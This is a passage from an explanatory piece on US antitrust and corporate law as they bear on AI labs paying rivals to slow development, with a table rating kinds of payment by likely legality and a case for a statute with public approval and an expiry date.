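Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom than most companies to make side payments because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Google's parent is an ordinary corporation, so its board would need to connect a payment to the company's long-term value. But no board may knowingly break the law for profit, so directors would need a sound answer to the antitrust question before signing.

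### Which payments need new law

| Payment | Likely position under current US law | Best route to legal certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power or findings for joint safety research | Probably lawful | Notification under the research Act |
| One company's own windfall pledge | Lawful if no agreement with rivals lies behind it | None needed |
| Windfall pledges that take effect only if rivals sign | Uncertain, since they aim to weaken competition | A business review letter, or a statute |
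| Cash, chips or model access in return for slower research | Probably illegal | A statute, or an agreement under section 708 |
| Profit or revenue shared among rival labs | Probably illegal | A statute like the newspaper exemption |
| Large stakes in each other | At serious risk under merger law | Merger review, or a statute |
| Government payments for keeping within a limit | Lawful if Congress authorises them | The authorising statute |

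An American statute should name both the limit and the payments it permits. If it exempted only "safety cooperation", labs could lawfully test one another's models but would still risk triple damages for the payments that might keep them in a pact. The statute should also require public approval of the terms and an expiry date, because an exemption for slowing down could otherwise protect the leading labs from competition long after the danger had passed.
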